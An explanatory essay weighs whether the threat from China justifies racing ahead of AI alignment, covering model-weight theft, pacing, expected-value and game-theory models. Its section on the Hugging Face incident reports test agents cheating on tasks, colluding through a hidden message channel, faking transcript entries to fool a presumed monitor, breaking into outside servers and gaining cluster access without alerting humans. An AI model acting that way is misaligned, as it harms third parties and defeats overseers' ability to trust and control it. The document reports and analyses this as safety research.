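# Does the threat from rival states justify racing ahead of AI alignment?

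## What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in the US government treat the outcome as a matter of national security. Many officials and company leaders see China as the main danger, because it could steal America's best AI systems or build better ones first. Others, including some at the same companies, think the systems themselves are more dangerous, because developers do not yet know how to make very capable AI reliably do what they intend. The two sides disagree about whether developers should slow down to make their systems safer, which would give safety researchers more time but would give China the same extra time. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described the choice as one between falling behind and losing control.

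### The basic terms

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called the *model weights*. Its developer sets them by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model performs well. RAND, a US research organisation, described the weights in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. If a spy copied the weights of an unreleased model from a company's server, the company would still have its model and might not notice the theft. The spy's employers would have the model too, without paying to develop it, and could remove its safeguards.

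*Compute* means the chips, and the time on them, that developers use to train and run AI models. US export controls on advanced chips aim to limit China's compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the controls had perhaps tripled what Chinese developers paid for it.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an old example of failure, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over because its score rewarded that, although its designers wanted it to finish the race.

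*Loss of control* is an outcome in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched one version, which Axios summarised. It involves AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running commands on a computer. The agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, with no human in charge.

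A country's *lead* is how far its best AI is ahead of another country's, usually given in months. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted at once. Leads are hard to measure and can shrink quickly. A month later, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks as an agent.

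*Racing* means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, even if that means less safety work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticised the proposal for urging a militarised race on thin evidence.

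*Pacing* means deliberately developing frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day, below top speed so that safety work can keep up. A company might finish one model and put off training the next until outside evaluators have examined it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stresses that pacing does not mean a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and asks outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability comes into existence in a country or in the world.

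### Theft and being overtaken

People who worry about a rival state usually believe two things, which call for different responses.

One belief is that the rival may steal what American companies already have, which calls for protection. The measures Aschenbrenner considers necessary include data centres with no connection to the outside, strict vetting of staff, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. These measures are meant to protect both the model weights and the research secrets behind them. The secrets are harder to guard because employees who leave take the knowledge with them. Aschenbrenner estimates that obtaining the secrets could be worth as much as having ten, or even a hundred, times more compute.

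The other belief is that the rival may get there first with its own chips and staff, which securing American data centres would not prevent. A government that fears being overtaken can try to hold the rival back, for instance with export controls, or it can speed up its own side. How urgent speed seems depends on how bad it would be to come second. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces three ideas that became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Someone who holds all three would expect even a narrow loss to be permanent.

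*Distillation* is one way of catching up that falls between theft and independent progress. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies the stronger model's ability without needing its weights. Anthropic cites distillation and evasion of the chip controls as reasons Chinese developers have stayed close behind. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation. The defence is to control who can query a model and how many queries they can make.

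Theft can also cause a country to be overtaken, which is one reason people treat the two beliefs as one. Aschenbrenner's worst case starts with China stealing a model that can do AI research, just before such models start improving AI very quickly. The American lead disappears overnight, and both countries then rush through the most dangerous period. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a companion essay in *Situational Awareness*, adds that every month of lead matters for safety as well as for power. Aschenbrenner therefore wants both protection against theft and a lead, and gives safety as a reason for each.

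Other writing moves much more directly from the risk of theft to the case for speed. The summary of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the US consultancy Gladstone AI, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. It gives this as the reason for growing calls for government involvement, up to and including the commission's Manhattan Project. But the commission wanted a project for racing, and a project could keep spies out or go faster without doing the other.

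An *espionage-centred framing* describes AI risk chiefly as the danger that a rival state steals models or research secrets. Few people in the debate deny this danger. The disagreement is over whether governments that adopt this framing end up moving from protecting models and secrets to racing. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in The Cairo Review, makes a related criticism of Anthropic. It agrees that democratic governments need a strategy for securing model weights, but objects that the company too often merges the need for safety rules with the need for a decisive American advantage over China.

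### The break-in at Hugging Face

The danger of racing depends on whether misalignment is a real problem in the AI that companies are building now. The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No human had told them to do this.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in some software and retrieve a secret string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Two of them work for METR, an organisation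 that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

Many of the tasks had no solution. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them discovered that it could create folders in a software package store that all the agents shared, and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way, and they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the hacking. They had also read the paper describing the test, and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would study their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was running no such check, so the calculated flag would have been enough to pass.

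Agents then tried to fool a check that did not exist. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to get the test to load them. They also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts contain such faked entries, though all those the investigators found were small trials. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

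The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents used flaws in the platform to read files on its servers and then run their own commands there. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

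To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The system labeled 97 agents as trying to get at the scorer or information about it, 89 as trying to find solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. OpenAI instead emphasizes attempts to look up solutions online, which it names as a main cause. Both accounts trace the attack to agents trying to cheat on a test.

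The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another observed that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and carried on. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Other OpenAI agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. The outside investigation did not cover that later stage because OpenAI had limited it to events up to 13 July, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigation also did not establish how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have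 done more serious harm. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and found that those systems made mistakes. These limitations don't put the main facts in doubt, since OpenAI's own report agrees on them.

By the definitions above, the incident was a clear case of misalignment and a temporary failure of control, but not a full loss of control, because people stopped the agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over computers across the internet. He gives the incident as one of two reasons he now favours pacing. The other is AI's growing role in building its own successors.

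### The two arguments in steps

Critics of the espionage-centred framing argue as follows.

1. People who see a rival state as the main danger judge AI policy by what it does to the lead.
2. Time that developers spend on alignment instead of new capabilities shortens the lead, so they count a safety delay as a gain for the rival.
3. Governments and companies therefore come to treat delays as unaffordable, even when their own researchers report that alignment is unsolved. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned in this way in 2026, saying that America cannot pause because China won't.
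4. A misaligned system is dangerous whichever country builds it. A government that refuses delays in order to win therefore makes loss of control more likely, for its own citizens as well as for everyone else.

Defenders of strict security reply with an argument that starts from the file.

1. Whoever copies a model's weights, and has the compute to run them, gets the model without the cost of developing it, and can discard its safeguards.
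2. A theft at a critical moment wipes out the lead. Both countries then rush, and neither has time for alignment.
3. Any careful plan therefore needs secure models first, including a plan to slow down. A country cannot use its lead for safety work if a thief has already removed the lead.
4. Protection favours neither racing nor caution. A government with secure models can still choose its speed.

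Aschenbrenner supplies most of the reasoning in the first three steps of this reply. He argues that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. He also accepts that security slows the work, but argues that the country does better to keep its secrets and work at 90% of full speed than to have everything stolen.

A person can accept those three steps and still accept the critics' whole argument. They can believe that stolen weights would ruin any careful plan and that a government preoccupied with theft will never choose one. The two sides directly disagree about whether security is neutral. Its defenders focus on what protection makes possible, while the critics focus on what officials will do once they think of AI mainly as something to keep from China. Protection may also strengthen the incentive to race, because winning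 is worth more to a country that can keep what it has won, as the short forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out.

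## When would a rival's threat justify racing?

A government that races accepts a higher risk of losing control of its own AI. Racing could still be right if coming second would be bad enough and speed made it much less likely. Three documents set out the fullest case for keeping an American lead: Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*; Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project*; and Anthropic's *2028* (2026). They give strong reasons for wanting a lead, but those reasons justify racing only when combined with two further premises, one about speed and one about alignment, for which the documents offer little argument.

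### The case for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner starts from military power. He expects companies to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, and the country that has it to run billions of copies as scientists and engineers. Military research that would otherwise take a century might then take less than ten years, so a lead of a year or two would matter as much as a lead of decades does today. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

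Aschenbrenner thinks nuclear weapons would not protect a country that fell behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive.

Aschenbrenner expects China to compete hard once its leaders see the stakes. In 2024 its factories could already make chips with the 7-nanometre process used for Nvidia's A100 processor, and over the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It lacked American algorithms, but he expected it to steal them. A Chinese victory might also be permanent, because a dictator with superintelligence would no longer depend, as past dictators did, on soldiers and police who could turn against him. He could replace them with robots that always obey. Aschenbrenner puts little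 hope in a treaty, because when a few months of progress could decide the outcome, either side could win by secretly breaking the agreement.

He also wants the lead as a safety margin, since the United States might have to pause for six months while AI is improving itself, or move much of its compute to alignment research. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a deal. The United States would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons.

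In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris also expect superintelligence to bring a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. They argue that an American lead would keep a superweapon out of China's hands, give researchers more time to learn how to control superintelligence, and put the technology in a country with courts and elections, where a single ruler is less likely to seize it.

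But the Harrises add qualifications that weaken the case as an argument for speed. They think the United States has no real lead until its AI companies are secure, since American advances may reach the Chinese government before they reach American security agencies. They also think American acceleration may not give developers enough time to learn to control superintelligence, because nobody knows how hard that will be. They therefore want the government to delay China's progress as well. They warn that developers who get close to superintelligence without knowing how to control it might do more harm than good by continuing.

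Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the US government has tightened its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China gets the abilities of a new American model only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules for the technology. In the second, the government has left loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic illustrates the stakes with Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

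Most of Anthropic's proposals would slow China down rather than speed up American research. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and promote exports of American AI. It also wants Congress to make clear that distillation through fake accounts is illegal. The plan relies on America's large advantage in chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also describes how smuggling and the use of data centres abroad reduce this advantage. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled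 chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because current law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

Anthropic also warns that a close race would discourage safety work. If Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, it expects that companies in both countries would release models sooner and with fewer checks, and that governments would avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Critics of the espionage-centred framing describe the same pressure, but they want governments to accept delays even when the lead is short, whereas Anthropic hopes to avoid the pressure by getting well ahead.

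The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make development safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Anthropic believes China is more likely to cooperate when it is far behind, but neither Ding nor Anthropic offers much evidence.

### From wanting a lead to racing

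Someone who wants to stay ahead might do it by holding the rival back, by guarding secrets or by building more data centres. Racing needs a longer argument with five premises:

1. Being first gives a decisive advantage.
2. The rival will not stop.
3. The rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
4. Speed raises the chance of winning.
5. The added risk of losing control is smaller than the gain.

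Calling China the main threat supports at most the first three. Suppose an intelligence agency proved that the Chinese government wants superintelligence, has spies in every American AI company and would use the technology to entrench its rule. Officials would then know a good deal about China's intentions, on which the current evidence is mixed, and about what a Chinese victory would mean. But they would not know whether faster American research lengthens the lead or gives China more to copy, or how much more likely a rushed system is to escape control. That added risk depends on the state of alignment research and would be the same if China did not exist. Even the belief that being first is decisive is mainly about the technology.

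Some officials simply assert that the added risk is worth taking. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote this as an example of thinking they oppose. The Harrises come closer to an argument. They are optimistic that researchers can solve control well enough for a national project, and they don't want fear of failure to hold the country back. But they report that AI alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at 10% to 80%, and rarely lower. Those figures come from conversations with 12 current or former researchers at leading companies, a small sample, though people with and without a financial stake in the companies gave similar answers.

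Amodei fears a Chinese victory but rejects racing. In a passage of his September 2026 essay that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?*, he warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". He expects Chinese developers to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and thinks that if they got through safely they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and says in the same paragraph that developers need to slow down.

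Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would go further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

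### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that one country will win, and that there are three kinds of result. An American victory with the AI under control counts as 1. Loss of control counts as 0, whoever causes it. A Chinese victory with the AI under control counts as *v*, a number between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the chance that the United States wins, *r* the chance that it loses control of its AI if it wins, and *s* the chance that China loses control if China wins. The expected value is then

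Value = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − s)v

The first part covers an American victory that stays under control, and the second covers a Chinese victory that stays under control, at a lower value.

Suppose that without racing the United States has a 70% chance of winning (p = 0.7) and a 10% chance of losing control (r = 0.1). China's chance of losing control is 30% (s = 0.3), and a safe Chinese victory is worth 0.3. The possibility of a safe American victory contributes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the expected value, and that of a safe Chinese victory contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063, for a total of 0.693.

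Suppose racing raises the chance of winning to 90%. The second part shrinks to 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.021, because China wins less often. The total is 0.9(1 − r) + 0.021, which exceeds 0.693 only if r is below about 0.25. Racing therefore gives a higher total than not racing if it raises the risk of losing control from 10% to 20%, but not if it raises it to 30%.

The limit depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be:

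| Worth of a safe Chinese victory (v) | Value without racing | Racing pays only if r stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 0.630 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.756 | 0.21 |
| 1 (as good as an American victory) | 0.840 | 0.14 |

Even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control should stop racing once the risk passes 30%. Someone who thinks it would be worse can use a negative v, which raises the limit to about 46% at v = −1. The limit in the last row is above 10% only because the example assumes that China is more likely than the United States to lose control.

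Every input is a guess. The 10% for American loss of control is the bottom of the range the Harrises heard from researchers. If the American risk were 40% and China's 60%, with v at 0.3, racing would stop being justified once it added about 11 percentage points of risk, compared with 15 in the original example.

Anthropic cites some evidence for the assumption that China is more careless. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies published any safety test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those tests measured whether a model will help a malicious user, which does not show how likely it is to act against its own developers. The most serious known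 case of that, the attack on Hugging Face, involved an American company's agents.

The result depends most on how much racing raises the chance of winning. With v at 0.3, if racing raised the chance from 70% to only 75%, it would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 15%. Someone who is sure China is dangerous but unsure that speed helps should therefore tolerate very little extra risk.

The example also shows the difference between gaining a lead and racing. Suppose chip controls raised the American chance of winning from 70% to 90% without any rushing, leaving the risk of losing control at 10%. The value would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.021 = 0.831. Racing could match that only if it added no risk. Anthropic's proposals have this advantage over racing, if they work. But the formula leaves out the drawbacks of controls. ChinAI warns that controls may push China to build its own advanced chips sooner.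 Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which raised the possibility that China would move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

The formula also assumes that China's behaviour stays fixed. If China responded to American racing by cutting its own safety work, s would rise, and if it sped up too, p might not change. Models with two strategic players account for such responses.

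### Would being first be decisive?

The formula assumes that somebody wins. The philosopher Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. In the 2025 LessWrong essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes whether such an advantage is possible in principle from whether the United States could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and doubts the second. The United States had far stronger forces than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three wars to install or keep the government it wanted, and it has no comparable superiority over China.

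These wars are consistent with Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, because a country with superior weapons can destroy an army in 100 hours and still fail to get a government that does what it wants. A defender of the race could answer that the United States would only need to stop China from building superintelligence or bring it to the negotiating table, not govern it.

Mateusz doubts that the United States would use even that much power. It did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s to keep it from catching up in nuclear weapons, nor did it attack North Korea in the early 2000s. A cyberattack would be less drastic, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China would be a much harder target than Iran. The difficulty of a cyberattack has become a weaker argument since 2025, because models like Mythos Preview can now find and combine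 vulnerabilities on their own. An attacker would still need intelligence about closely guarded Chinese facilities and the will to risk a war. If neither side could enforce a victory, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with both countries better armed but no safer.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of an AI race. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no comparable finish line. The leader has the better system for a while, and could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line. It expects a continuing contest, but thinks an advantage in chips can grow over time, because companies with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use their models to build the next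 ones.

Arbel and Tokson reply that knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also spreads ability. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese companies had used. If each American advance soon reaches China, faster American research also speeds up Chinese research, and racing does much less to raise America's chance of winning.

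Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the makers of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed ahead for decades, because copying these technologies takes enormous investment and practical know-how that can't be downloaded. This suggests that America's most durable advantage is in chips and the factories that make them. A country can protect that advantage without rushing its safety work.

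A lead in models might also take a long time to turn into power. Anthropic expects a military to field a new AI ability "in weeks, not years". ChinAI disputes this on historical grounds. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and Ding found similarly slow change across more than ten similar technologies. Even the three engineers at OpenAI who built a product entirely with AI-written code had to reorganise their work, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Bauschard argues that a better model does not supply the minerals, factories, engineers and trained units that a drone force needs. One country could have the best model while the other had AI working in more of its factories.

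### The reply from self-improving AI

Defenders of the race have a strong reply to this: AI may soon improve itself. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If two countries stay six months apart on the same accelerating path, the gap in ability between their systems widens, because each six months brings more progress than the last. At some point the leader might have superintelligence while its rival has AI at about human level. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive depends on this, as does his doubt about treaties.

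Arguments from past technologies are weaker if AI can improve itself, which electricity could not do. A system that can do engineers' work might also shorten the time factories and armies need to adapt. One reader objected that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of massive improvement in a short time. Ding does mention self-improvement, but he expects organisations to take time to adjust even then.

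Arbel and Tokson accept that AI that improves itself could make a lead last, but only if progress keeps compounding, which they doubt. New technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and AI has so far needed many times more compute for each equal gain in performance. They expect hardware and electricity to set the limits, and China has been adding generating capacity far faster than the United States. They think China's systems would soon catch up once they also began improving themselves. Their argument is weakest if the leader needs to stay ahead for only a few months, because the follower would then catch up too late.

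The evidence has moved towards the defenders since these critics wrote. In April 2025 Mateusz wrote that it was uncertain whether the necessary kind of self-improvement was possible in the near term. By September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation, at Anthropic and across the industry. In the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei added that AI could not yet build its successors without any human involvement, but might be able to soon. Nobody has yet shown how large a gap this acceleration produces between two countries, or how long the gap lasts.

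But rapid self-improvement also makes losing control more likely. Amodei favours pacing partly because self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Aschenbrenner expects the greatest safety risks in the same months when a small lead would be decisive. Anyone who relies on rapid self-improvement to show that being first matters can't also assume that the risk of losing control stays near 10%. In the worked example, racing through that period would be a mistake if it raised the risk above 30%, even for a government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as losing control.

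## What happens to the case for racing when both sides can lose control of AI?

The worked example left out how rivals respond to each other. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can include those responses. Researchers who have modelled AI races mostly agree that hostility between rivals makes a race more dangerous. They disagree about whether sensible rivals would race at all, largely because they assume different payoffs.

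### How enmity lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

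A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays only if

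s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader can raise its safety as far as D/e without tempting the follower to overtake, so it can be completely safe if D is at least as large as e.

Suppose one team leads by 0.2. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5, because the follower expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and no more than 0.3 by overtaking. If enmity rises to 0.8 and the leader keeps the same safety level, the follower expects only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by staying behind, so it would rush. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.25, where the follower expects 0.05 from either option. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%, although neither team's ability has changed.

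This is the clearest formal version of the objection to framing the problem around espionage. Officials who describe a rival as the main threat treat its victory as worse, which raises e. The same formula also supports seeking a lead, because doubling D to 0.4 would return safety to 0.5.

The charge is incomplete, however, because the e in the inequality is the follower's enmity, and it is the follower who decides whether to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so this distinction doesn't matter in their paper. But if the United States is ahead, American hostility lowers American safety only if it makes China's leaders more hostile or fearful in return, or if American officials wrongly think they are behind. The first condition is plausible, since a government that plans on lasting military superiority gives its rival good reason to fear its victory.

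*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a more extreme version. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most things people can. The paper defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Under this definition, any country that pauses becomes less secure, so both countries cut alignment work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the definition, which has no term for disaster. The model describes fairly well how a government would behave if it judged every decision by its lead over its rival.

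### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know more or less about each other. They drew each team's ability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Ceiling on ability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
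|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. An intelligence report that a rival is catching up can therefore make a race more dangerous even when the report is accurate. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar effect.

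In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers knew almost nothing about their own or each other's abilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Today companies sell their models and outsiders test them, so the case where everyone knows both sides' abilities is probably closest to the present race.

A newer model leads to the opposite conclusion about secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster, which would end both companies' profits, grows as the best AI model gets further ahead of safety research. The companies race if the risk is low and pace themselves, without any government telling them to, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

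Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, but by only 5% if both kept pace with safety research, which moves at half of racing speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so both companies do better by keeping pace once racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year.

Pacing is harder to sustain when a company can hide its newest models for a time, because it can build a larger lead before its competitor notices. In the 2013 model each team makes one choice, so it can use information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model companies respond to what they see, so they can also use information to check that the other is holding back. Their model seems closer to real AI development, which goes on for years. If so, secrecy about internal models has a drawback that the 2013 model leaves out.

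### Why racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question whether winning safely is a good result for the winner, as it is in the models so far. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

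The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence could neutralise nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep its progress secret, but this would be hard because the project would need enormous data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

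Espionage makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the United States gains little by racing. If strict security keeps the spies out, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war, but players in an exercise don't face real nuclear retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a government would attack. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless research. They expect this to change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about accidents, since a race could push governments to automate nuclear decisions and leave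 each side unsure which was stronger.

The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but a system that could defeat any army would be the worst one to lose control of. They also think a decisive advantage would require very fast progress, and they expect, as Amodei does, that such progress would make control harder.

The last danger is to the winner's own country. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A project run quickly and in secret would also give the public little chance to set limits. The worked example counted an American victory with the AI under control as 1. If such a victory might end American democracy, it is worth less than 1, and the government should accept less risk to get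 it. The Harrises' point about courts and elections is a reason to prefer an American victory, but it isn't a reason to rush towards one.

### The trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement to stop would collapse unless something punished cheating. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use this framing in a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. But in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

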